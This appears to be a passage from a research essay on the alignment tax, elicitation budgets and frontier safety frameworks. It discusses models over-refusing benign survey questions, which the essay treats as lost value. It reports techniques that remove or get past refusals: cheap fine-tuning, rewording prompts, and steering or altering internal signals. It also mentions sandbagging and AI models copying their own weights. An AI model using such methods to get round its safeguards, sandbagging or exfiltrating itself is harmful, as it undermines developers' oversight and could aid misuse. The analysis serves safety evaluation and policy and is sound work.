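| Fine-tuning on the lost ability | The final weights or a hosted fine-tuning service, and training examples | The developer, a weight holder or a fine-tuning customer | Residual loss |

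Outsiders can use the first two methods only if the developer has published the model from before safety training, and they would then be doing the safety training themselves. If the model is closed, outsiders can't use the first three methods, and those who can only send prompts can't use any of the four.

DG-Hard and weight averaging also do little for a threat actor. Anyone who has both sets of weights already has a version without the safety training and can use that, unless the later training added an ability they want. These methods could therefore lower the alignment tax without making dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

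### The recovered model must still be safe

A developer who kept the weights from before safety training can recover all of the lost ability without further training, by going back to them. For s1.1-32B, this would raise the average reasoning score from 32.49 to 63.40, a recovered fraction of 1, but it would also raise the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 60.4%. If this counted as a recovery, every developer with a backup could claim an alignment tax of zero.

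Recovery therefore reduces the alignment tax only if the model remains safe. Suppose the developer sets a minimum safety score, *F*. For a budget of *b*,

*benign score at b = the best benign score among versions that cost no more than b and have a safety score of at least F*

*hazard score at b = the best hazard score among all versions that cost no more than b*

The studies above generally report safety alongside ability, but this rule is an inference from them. The hazard score sets no minimum for safety because someone seeking dangerous help doesn't mind if the model becomes unsafe, and may want it to.

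The same cheap recovery can thus prove that a hazard is present without proving that the alignment tax is small. Suppose that $200 of fine-tuning removed the refusals from the DirectRefusal version of s1.1-32B and also restored its full reasoning ability. If that ability was what a threat actor needed, the tester should count the hazard as present at $200. The alignment tax at $200 could still be 31 points, because the developer can't responsibly release the only version with its reasoning restored.

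A strict developer would set *F* at the safety score reached by the original safety training, so that a repair couldn't give up any safety. A developer could also choose a lower score that it considers acceptable for the product. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) similarly treats safety as something to keep above a threshold rather than maximise.

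### A calculation from published scores

One real repair that Sun and colleagues tested was averaging the weights of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from before and after safety training. This requires no further training, so it takes almost no compute. The safety score measures resistance to harmful requests on StrongReject.

| Test | Before safety training | After safety training | After averaging the weights |
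|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.28 | 43.25 | 62.11 |
| Safety (StrongReject) | 56.59 | 99.87 | 83.29 |

*gross loss = 67.28 − 43.25 = 24.03 points*

*recovered fraction = (62.11 − 43.25) / 24.03 = 0.78*

*residual loss = 67.28 − 62.11 = 5.17 points*

*change in safety = 83.29 − 99.87 = −16.58 points*

A developer who required a safety score of 80 could accept the averaged model and report an alignment tax of about 5 points. One who required 90 would have to reject it, and the tax would remain 24 points. That developer could try a mixture closer to the safety-trained weights, which would probably recover less reasoning ability and give up less safety, but Sun and colleagues report only one mixture.

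Gradient projection does better under the stricter requirement, a safety score of 90. It scores 94.48 on safety and 57.67 on IFEval, which leaves a loss of about 10 points in instruction following. It recovers less of that ability than averaging does, but the model scores higher on the safety test.

A single safety score can also hide opposite changes on different tests. On toxic requests from real conversations, averaging reduced the model's refusal rate from 59.4% to 36.0%. Safety training had lowered the refusal rate on questions about stereotypes, and averaging raised it from 72.6% to 89.5%, almost back to its original level. A developer should choose the safety tests and the minimum score for each before looking at the results.

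### When ordinary training erodes safety

Training a model on a lost ability is the most obvious way to restore it, but even harmless training can weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some versions had received extra safety training and complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard set. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions, one Llama version complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests.

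The training method made a large difference. When the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, a common way to save memory, the same version complied with 24.5% of the requests. After 5,000 examples, compliance rose to 58.8%. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66 to 52, so a more careful attempt to restore an ability might do less damage to safety.

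Restoring the refusals took little data. For both model families, 10 safety examples were enough to bring compliance back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Refusal was also a suppressed ability in these models. Starting the Llama model's answers with an apology reduced compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training. A model with 0% compliance might also refuse harmless requests, so a developer would need to test those separately.

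Restoring a model's safety after recovering its reasoning ability can reduce that ability again. Guo and colleagues restored safety in four versions of the Llama model that they had trained on 5,000 examples, and measured the effect on other abilities. MMLU scores rose slightly in all four, but one version lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers. If a developer had just used its budget to recover 16 points on such a test, a loss of that size would leave a gain of only about 5. *ThinkSafe* (2026) makes the general point that restoring safety to a reasoning model can itself cause a regression.

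The alignment-tax budget should therefore include the cost of the second repair, of checking whether safety has eroded, and of measuring the recovered ability again afterwards. Training on ten examples adds almost nothing to the computing bill, but the tests may cost much more than the training, and the developer may have to repeat both. None of these costs belong in the budget for a hazard test, because a threat actor has no reason to restore the refusals. The alignment-tax budget therefore has to be larger, even when both budgets cover the same first round of training.

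For reasoning models, the evidence on second repairs is weaker. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, made VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer with only 30 training prompts and largely kept its accuracy on mathematics. The method takes more work than the small number of prompts suggests, because each round creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has them answer the prompts, and moves the weights towards the copies with the best scores. A large commercial model grades the answers and also judged the final result, so independent graders might find a smaller improvement.

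Elicitation can affect safety even when it involves no training. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on, using the same weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who recovers a reasoning score by letting the model think for longer should therefore measure safety in that mode too.

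A developer can also try to restore safety while the model is running. The method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* monitors the model's reasoning and inserts short steering text when safety falls below a threshold. It requires no retraining, but the monitoring adds computation to every answer, so the alignment tax should include it for each answer rather than once. The method protects only models that the developer runs, because people who run the model on their own machines can leave the monitor out.

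## Knowledge withheld from people who can only send prompts

People who can only send prompts have to wait for the developer to repair the weights. Until then, how much they lose from safety training depends on how much they can recover through prompting alone.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, measured how often 26 models refused to answer 864 questions from two opinion surveys, the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They asked the questions for each of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa and compared the results with 1.53 million human responses. They classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, and 29 as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models with full assistant training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

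The paper calls this 11.5-point difference a "safety tax". It isn't an alignment tax, because it compares two sets of questions put to the same model, not the same questions before and after safety training. The difference also varies widely between models. It was 37.6 points for ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, while GPT-5 refused slightly fewer sensitive questions than benign ones and answered the sensitive ones more accurately than any other model tested.

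### Reading the answer behind a refusal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one. Zahraei and colleagues used those probabilities to estimate what a model would have answered if it hadn't refused:

1. Ask for a number on the survey's scale, and note the probabilities for the first word of the reply.
2. Keep only the probabilities of the valid numbers, and scale them up until they add to 100%.
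3. Calculate the average answer that they imply.
4. Compare it with the average answer in the survey.

*closeness = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)*

In an invented example with a scale from 1 to 4, a model gives a 90% probability to words that begin a refusal and 1%, 1%, 6% and 2% to the four numbers. Rescaled to total 100%, the numbers' probabilities become 10%, 10%, 60% and 20%, which gives an average answer of 2.9. If the survey average is 3.0, the closeness is 1 − 0.1/3, or about 0.97.

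When models did answer, the most probable number matched the answer they then gave 92.5% of the time, so the method has some validity. On the sensitive questions, the average closeness was 0.718 when models refused and 0.690 when they answered. The spread of the probabilities was also closer to the spread of human responses after a refusal. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly suppresses cultural knowledge instead of erasing it.

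The difference is small, however. When the researchers compared refusals and answers on the same question, it was 0.025, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Reversing the order of the answer labels in one model changed the closeness by an average of 0.147 per question, with a net shift of 0.070, so they don't rely on the figure for any single question. The difference in averages also disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, although the difference in spread remained.

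A model that spreads its probability across the answers could do well on this measure with little information about a country, because real populations are divided too. Zahraei and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the hidden probabilities favoured the majority view of the country in the prompt over the majority views of other countries. In most models, the probabilities favoured it only slightly or not at all. Much of the withheld knowledge may therefore have been a general impression of the region.

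The surveys are an imperfect standard of truth. The Arab Opinion Index uses face-to-face interviews, and people may not tell an interviewer what they really think about homosexuality, so a model that matches the survey average has matched what people were willing to say.

### Suppressed, or never known

To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers plotted how often models refused each of the 29 sensitive questions against how accurate their answers were. They classed 11 questions as suppressed, because models often refused them but otherwise answered fairly accurately. Models readily answered another nine but got them wrong, which the researchers attribute to missing or biased knowledge. Models had little trouble with the remaining nine.

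A statistical method that grouped the questions without a preset cut-off for refusals also separated the suppressed questions from the nine wrong ones. But the division by subject is less clear than the paper suggests. It describes answers about homosexuality as reasonably accurate and answers about gender equality as bad, yet it reports a closeness of 0.58 for both. Only the refusal rates differ, at 42% for homosexuality and 22% for gender equality.

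A wrong answer doesn't prove that knowledge is missing either. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in nine open-weight models. Some of them answered questions about Tiananmen Square with propaganda or evasion. Altering the internal signal for political sensitivity produced accurate answers in most of the models tested, so those models already contained the facts. In one model, the same change produced invented events. Suppression could therefore also explain the failures on some of the nine questions that Zahraei and colleagues attributed to missing knowledge.

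### What the training stages can establish

The better evidence that training caused the refusals comes from models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Excess refusal of sensitive questions rose from stage to stage in two families, OLMo-3 and Tulu-3. The table shows results for the largest OLMo-3 model, which the researchers asked to answer as a citizen of each country.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused (%) | Closeness when it answered |
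|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| Imitating sample answers | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled after the second row while accuracy did not fall, which fits suppression better than erasure. Refusals rose by 26 points from the second row but by 15 from the pre-trained model. The second row is the better baseline because the pre-trained model's "refusals" are probably failures to follow the instructions. The largest increase came in the last stage, which rewards answers that can be checked automatically, and it isn't obvious why that should make a model refuse survey questions. The table is good evidence that later training increased refusals, but it doesn't show that safety examples were the cause.

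Three people read 500 replies that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Correcting the labels lowered the average excess across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points and almost eliminated it in one small model.

Zahraei and colleagues also altered models' internal values directly. In one Llama model, strengthening a signal associated with refusal raised refusals from 3 of 20 questions to all 20. Weakening it eliminated refusals, but there were only three to eliminate. In a Tulu model, removing the signal at the most effective point ended every refusal, but removing random signals there ended 88% of them. As with the simplest password locks, almost any disturbance weakened the suppression. The researchers also copied the Tulu model's internal values from a question about a country it would discuss into the same question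 about a country it refused to discuss. This turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, but the answers may have reflected the model's views on the first country.

They did not examine the internals of any model as it was before assistant training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, and found that the internal structure representing partisanship survived the training but no longer drove the model's answers. This supports the same general explanation, though for a different subject and in a single small model.

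### The same refusal at two levels of access

A researcher with the weights can read the hidden probabilities with almost no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway. A person at a chat window sees only the refusal. The paper also reports such probabilities for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, whose weights are private, so a developer can let people read them without releasing the weights.

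Someone who can only send prompts can reword the question. Models were more willing to answer when asked how an average Jordanian would respond than when told to imagine being Jordanian. One OLMo model playing a Jordanian refused to say whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but when asked about the average Jordanian, it gave an answer equal to the survey average.

| Access | Method | Result on the sensitive questions |
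|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ask the model to answer as a citizen | 24.1% refused |
| Prompts | Ask how an average citizen would answer | 17.6% refused |
| Weights or word probabilities | Read the probabilities behind a refusal | A rough estimate for refused questions |

The refusal rates are averages over all 26 models. Rewording removed about a quarter of the refusals. The answers behind the remaining refusals were less accurate than the answers models gave, which suggests that rewording elicited the better-informed answers first. Rewording also brought answers closer to the average opinion but made them reproduce the spread of opinion less well.

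Residual loss therefore depends on access as well as on the size of the budget. A researcher who can read the model's probabilities may make the loss small for a few cents, while for someone who can only send prompts, it may stop falling however much they spend. If no wording works, the ability is suppressed for the researcher but lost for the person sending prompts, just as if safety training had erased it, although both are using the same model. That person may still find the answer in the public survey results, but without the model's help.

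A person's language and country also affect what they can get from a model. Asking about the average citizen in Arabic, Persian or Turkish produced slightly fewer refusals than asking in English, but closeness across all questions was lower, at 0.661 compared with 0.694. In Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Answers about Palestine were the most accurate, but models refused 35.2% of sensitive questions about it, the highest rate for any country. An evaluation that ignored refusals and scored only the answers would therefore make Palestinians look like the best-served group.

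### Variety that a prompt can bring back

Aligned models also tend to give much the same answer every time, even when many answers would be good. Someone who repeatedly asks for a joke about coffee may keep getting the same one. Researchers call this mode collapse, and users can reverse much of it through prompting alone.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to prefer the one with more typical wording. If two answers are equally good, training on such ratings changes their probabilities roughly as follows:

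*probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^γ, where γ is greater than 1*

Suppose two equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If γ is 5, they end up at about 88% and 12%. The model can still produce the second joke, but does so much less often.

Their remedy is to ask for several answers at once, each with its probability, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. Their most useful result for measuring recovery comes from poems written by a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. They scored variety by how much the poems differed in meaning, with a maximum of 100%. The pre-trained model scored 45.4%. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it scored 10.8% with a direct request and about 30% with the new prompt.

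The paper describes this as recovering 66.8% of the original variety, but that figure includes the variety that direct requests had kept. With the formula for the recovered fraction,

*recovered fraction = (30.3 − 10.8) / (45.4 − 10.8) = 0.56*

A single sentence thus closed a little over half of the gap, leaving a loss of about 15 points. Quality fell somewhat with the basic version of the prompt, though less in larger models, and someone who wants one poem has to generate five. On Leike's accounting, that is a tax of about 400% in extra output, though the tax is close to zero for someone who wants five poems.

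Later tests support the recovery but not this particular prompt. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that simply asking for a list of different answers often worked better. It suggests that the earlier comparison underrated lists because it used far fewer answers per question and didn't tune the list length. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the two methods about equal with a small Llama model. With GPT-4o, a plain request for up to 100 answers to simple questions covered 92.8% of the possible answers, compared with 87.2% when the model also had to give probabilities. Asking for several answers seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities.

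Geng and colleagues' own method takes more effort and recovers more variety. The model lists options for each main choice in an answer, such as a story's setting, and a separate program picks one at random. On open-ended chat questions with Opus 4.8, this produced 7.1 times as much variety as repeating the question, counting only answers of similar quality. It needs several requests per answer, so it suits a programmer better than somebody at a chat window. Neither of these 2026 papers compares its results with a model from before alignment training, so neither replicates the recovered fraction of 0.56.

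Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that changes at the time of use alone cannot fix the loss of variety. They traced the loss through the training stages of a smaller OLMo-3 model and found that turning off the model's written reasoning did not bring variety back, but they didn't try asking for a list. Their result shows that the loss is in the weights and that one simple change fails, but a different prompt may still recover the variety. People who have both the pre-trained and post-trained weights can also put some of the pre-trained layers back, as Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) did in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*.

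### Whether knowing a prompt belongs in the budget

The skill counted in an elicitation budget includes knowing which prompt to use. This skill is unusual because a good prompt can take a research team months to find but only seconds to use. After VentureBeat reported the method as a single sentence that anyone could add to a prompt, its readers could recover variety they couldn't have recovered the day before, even though the models hadn't changed.

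Someone testing for hazards should assume that a published prompt takes no effort to obtain, since a threat actor can read it too. The effort needed to obtain an unpublished prompt is harder to estimate, but the tester's own search time is a reasonable estimate because a determined person may find or buy the prompt.

In alignment-tax accounting, publishing the prompt isn't enough, because most customers will never read about it and may not even look for one. People who get a refusal know they are missing something, but a person who asks for one joke can't tell that thousands of others got the same joke. The recovered fraction is 0.56 for people who know the method and 0 for everyone else, so a single figure for all customers would depend on how many of them know it. A developer could extend the recovery to everyone, at a measurable cost, by building the request for several answers into the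 product.

The two prompts also differ in how long they are likely to work. A developer has little reason to stop people from asking for five poems. Rewording a question to get past a refusal looks much more like an attack, and the next version of the model may refuse the new wording too. If the rewording had removed an alignment tax, that update could bring the tax back.

### Wanted and unwanted refusals

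One objection to counting these recoveries is that a developer may have intended the refusal. Libyan survey respondents rated homosexuality 1.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). One OLMo model refused to answer as a Libyan, but answered 1 when asked about the average Libyan. A developer could reasonably not want a model to voice that opinion in character. In that case, a prompt that gets the model to do so weakens a safeguard without recovering anything of value.

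The objection is sound, but it means the account must first state which refusals were wanted, judging each request rather than a whole subject. Refusing to play a person who condemns homosexuality may be wanted, but refusing to report a published survey result probably isn't. The 17.6% of refusals that remained after rewording is therefore a better measure of lost knowledge, because those questions asked only what other people think.

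The recovered fraction should then include only the unwanted refusals:

*recovered fraction = unwanted refusals released / unwanted refusals at the start*

Suppose a model refuses 100 requests, and the developer has said in advance that it wanted 40 of them refused. With a new prompt, the model answers 27 of the 100, including 6 that the developer wanted refused. The recovered fraction is 21/60, or 0.35, and the other 6 answers should be reported as safety failures. A developer who labelled the refusals afterwards could claim to have wanted all 73 that remained, and report that the prompt had recovered the whole loss.

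Loss of variety needs the same treatment, because some of the variety in a pre-trained model consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues excluded the mistakes by measuring variety among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from wrong answers disappearing. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained. Using the pre-trained model's full variety as the reference score would overstate the tax in both cases, but much more for programming.

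People will disagree about the labels. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express these views, but they object that developers are deciding this implicitly, without consulting the communities concerned. An account could report the loss under both the developer's labels and labels chosen by users in the affected countries.

Even if the labels were agreed, an account that counted only refusals would miss part of the loss. In one family of models that Frank examined, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell to zero over three generations while slanted answers rose to the maximum on his scale. A count of refusals would show a complete recovery, but someone who can only send prompts still couldn't get the facts and would no longer be warned by a refusal.

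## Whose budget the safety frameworks and the EU code prescribe

What people can do with a model also affects how hard its developer should test it for hazards. Several companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The European Union has a code of practice with a similar purpose. OpenAI's framework and the EU code define the hazard budget by the people whose efforts a tester should match, not by a sum of money.

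### OpenAI's rule

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". They use the model's most capable settings, the best supporting software available at the time, and a version that almost never refuses. They should also adjust their effort to the access people will have, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI is going to release its weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

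Part of this budget is the same at every access level. The testers use a version that almost never refuses, so they treat refusals as already gone, even for a model that customers can only prompt. OpenAI considers separately whether refusals, monitoring and other safeguards would stop a malicious user, so it can find that a closed model has a dangerous capability and still release it if it judges the safeguards strong enough.

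A change in access can also require a new assessment. OpenAI's examples include enabling fine-tuning and releasing the weights of an existing model. The requirement applies if the change makes earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable", which leaves OpenAI some discretion. If OpenAI had tested a model only with prompts and tools, it would plainly need to test the model again before releasing the weights, but if it had fine-tuned the model in the first test, it might reasonably rely on the old result.

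OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. In it, the company commits to considering the release strategy when it chooses safeguards. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

### What the EU code requires

Independent experts prepared the EU code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The full text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has an appendix on elicitation. Developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must also,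 at a minimum:

1. match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario; and
2. match the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools that other software will give it.

The first of these works much like OpenAI's rule. The state-of-the-art requirement differs because it applies whoever the attacker is. On a plain reading, a developer who expects only unskilled people using a chat window still has to use leading techniques. But the code gives fine-tuning only as an example of such a technique, so a developer could argue that some models don't need it.

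"State of the art" also describes the quality of a technique, not how much of it to use. One developer could apply the newest fine-tuning method for an hour and another for a month. A further appendix gives a little more guidance on amount, requiring that evaluation teams have adequate time, staff and computing. It also requires access, where appropriate, to the model's internal values and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 business days for most risks but gives no figure for computing.

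Developers write the risk scenarios themselves, so they choose the attacker they have to match. A company that imagines a lone amateur can justify a smaller budget than one that imagines a funded group. The code limits this freedom by listing factors developers should consider, such as the release strategy, how easily someone could remove the safeguards or steal the model, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

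Developers must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must describe how the developer elicited the model, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. An official who thought the assumed attacker was too weak could therefore object. Outsiders will find that harder, since developers have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

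The second item in the list, on expected use, is still part of the hazard test, because a model may be harmless alone but dangerous in software that lets it run programs. The same wording would make a sensible budget for alignment-tax accounting, since it describes the help customers will have, but the code doesn't use it for that. A recital, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. But developers don't have to report how much useful ability their safeguards removed.

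### Which threat actor a profile describes

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, describes threat actors in more detail. For each of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, it describes the people the model might help. The table lists these descriptions alongside profiles from other documents.

| Source | Person or group | What the profile is for |
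|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" threshold in biology | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Deciding whether the model gives dangerous help |
| OpenAI, "Critical" threshold in biology | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat | Deciding whether the model gives dangerous help |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees | Deciding whether the model gives dangerous help |
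| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Deciding whether the model gives dangerous help |
| EU code, non-state outsiders | About ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million | Protecting the weights from theft |
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | A technical expert with a seven-figure compute budget | Setting the elicitation budget |

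Only the last profile is an elicitation budget. The novice in OpenAI's framework is the person who would use the model's help to make a weapon, and someone else may have fine-tuned the model.

The €1 million in the EU code is what the group might spend on the operation to steal the weights, not an elicitation budget. The definition sets no limit on what the group could spend on the model afterwards, but thieves with that much money could presumably afford the fine-tuning that the studies of refusals and filtering describe.

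Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and doesn't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For known weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the weights. For novel weapons, the argument should cover well-resourced groups that modify stolen weights. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

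### How much developers disclose

Written rules are of limited use if nobody can see whether a company followed them. In *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compares what eight developers disclosed about their elicitation methods. It looks at one model from each developer and uses the EU appendix as the standard.

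| Developer and model | Elicitation methods disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More computation per question, tools, prompts revised after failures, versions trained not to refuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, supporting software, extra training such as versions that don't refuse |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated attempts, tools, supporting software, improved prompts |
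| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

The three developers that disclosed their methods all kept the weights of these models private. Readers would most want to know the budget for open-weight models, such as Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6. However, the comparison covers only what developers disclosed, and they may have done work they didn't publish. Some of the models are also older than the code. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba aren't on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code, so they didn't break a promise to follow it by not disclosing their methods.

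Even the fuller disclosures don't give a complete budget. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 doesn't specify which evaluations used each technique. Google DeepMind reported the time allowed on tests of machine-learning research as 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, but a model that needed 90 minutes to finish a task could succeed only in the longer runs. A budget stated only as total hours would therefore leave out the length of each run, which can change the result.

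The December 2025 assessment gave one company's framework 75% for linking elicitation to attackers' resources, but it judged only the written rule. A company could test more or less thoroughly than its rule suggests. To check, an outsider would need to know the assumed attacker, the amount spent on elicitation and the resulting score, all for the same test. Zhang found that major open-weight developers had largely not published descriptions of threat actors, which suggests that information about the assumed attacker is often missing.

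### Why the hazard budget should depend on access

The simplest argument for OpenAI's rule is that it matches what attackers can do. A person who can only send prompts can't run a thousand steps of fine-tuning, however much money they have. In the invented example, the hazard score was 10 after safety training and 58 after $1,000 of elicitation, against a danger threshold of 50. If reaching 58 requires the weights, and nobody outside the company will get them, then customers can't reach that score.

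Treating an attack that customers couldn't carry out as a real threat would cause a false alarm. The developer might delay a useful product or add safeguards that refuse harmless questions, and so increase the alignment tax unnecessarily. The problem grows with the elicitation budget, since enough training can teach a model abilities it never had.

A budget that depends on access also gives developers a reason to restrict access. Under OpenAI's rule, keeping the weights private makes the required test easier to pass, which is reasonable as long as they stay private. If every model had to pass the same million-dollar test, publishing the weights wouldn't change the result.

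False alarms matter less if a hazard verdict doesn't automatically stop the release. OpenAI can release a model at its High threshold with sufficient safeguards, so too large an elicitation budget may lead it to add unnecessary monitoring rather than withhold the model. That option is much weaker for an open-weight model because anyone can remove the safeguards, so both a false alarm and a missed hazard would have serious consequences.

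### Theft and later release

The rule's main weakness is that access can widen after the test. Someone may steal the weights, or the developer may decide a year later to publish them.

A planned release is easier to handle than a theft because the developer can run a new test first, as OpenAI's framework provides. Under the European Commission's code, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new risk assessment before putting the change on the market. These rules work only if somebody decides in advance to release or change the model, so they don't help if it is stolen before the evaluation.

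A developer could treat the theft of model weights as a security problem, testing the hazard with the access that customers have and protecting the weights well enough that nobody else gets more. The EU code requires signatories to protect weights until they publish or securely delete them. Signatories must guard against outsiders, hostile employees and AI models that might copy their own weights. Anthropic's recommendations go further at the threshold for automated research, where a developer should guard against misuse by any employee, including the chief executive.

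But a developer can't decide how well to guard the weights without knowing what a thief could do with them, so it has to run the larger test anyway. A model needs much stronger protection if $1,000 of fine-tuning would make it a serious help with weapons than if $1 million would achieve nothing. Access should determine what the developer does with the result. A score that only someone with the weights can reach is a reason to strengthen security if the model is closed, or to withhold the weights if the developer had planned to release them.

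This reply also answers the worry about false alarms. A company could report that the hazard is absent at $1,000 for people who send prompts but present at $1,000 for people with the weights. Both verdicts would be true, and neither would require the company to withdraw the hosted product while the weights were secure. Reporting both would take one more round of fine-tuning, which was small in most of the experiments with password-locked and unlearned models but could be large for a frontier model.

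The EU code exempts developers from protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. But the exception also needs to specify an elicitation budget for the comparison. A model that does worse than the downloadable one on ordinary prompts may do better once each has had $1,000 of fine-tuning, and a thief would care about the second comparison.

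### When the same effort buys more

A test can also become outdated while access stays the same, because computing gets cheaper and people find better prompts, tools and training methods. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model.

If an attacker has $100 and the cost of fine-tuning halves every year, that $100 will buy what $800 buys today after three years, and what $1,600 buys today after four. In the invented example, the hazard was absent at $100 and present at $1,000. A tester who matched the attacker's current budget would find no hazard, but that finding would be wrong in a little over three years, even if the model and the attacker's budget stayed the same.

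One way the frameworks deal with this is to test again. OpenAI watches for changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Signatories to the EU code must update their reports if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, new tools, more computation at the time of use and a material improvement in evaluation methods. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

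The six-month rule has a gap. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, and a new fine-tuning method discovered elsewhere doesn't change any of these in the obvious sense. The separate rule about better evaluation methods should still apply, but it depends on the developer noticing the new method and judging that it matters. Repeating the elicitation on a fixed date would rely less on that judgement.

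Retesting is most useful when the developer can act on the result. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can add safeguards or turn it off. For an open-weight model, a new result can give governments a warning and discourage the next release, but the developer can't withdraw the copies already on people's computers.

The other response is to leave a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous before its score reaches the danger threshold. The EU code requires an "appropriate" margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and people getting round safeguards. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could keep using its standard safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Neither phrase specifies how many points the margin should be.

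In the invented example, the score at $100 was 22 and the threshold was 50, so the tester would have needed a margin of at least 28 points to catch the hazard that appeared at $1,000. A margin of 20 points would look cautious but would still be too small. The tester could find out how large a margin is needed by testing at several budgets and seeing how steeply the score rises, although a score can stay flat for a while and then jump.

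Open-weight models need larger margins because retesting them can do so little. A developer about to publish weights should budget for what attackers will be able to afford while the model is still worth attacking. If costs halve every year and the model is worth attacking for four years, an attacker's $100 will eventually buy what $1,600 buys today, so the developer should spend $1,600 on the test. The horizon can be finite because attackers may eventually be able to download a better model, and the old one would then add little to the danger.

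People without access to the weights can also pass on a restored ability, by sharing the prompt or the training data. The budget for each access level should therefore depend mainly on the resources of the best-equipped person who has that access and is willing to share, and much less on how many others could have restored the ability themselves.

### One attacker and the average user

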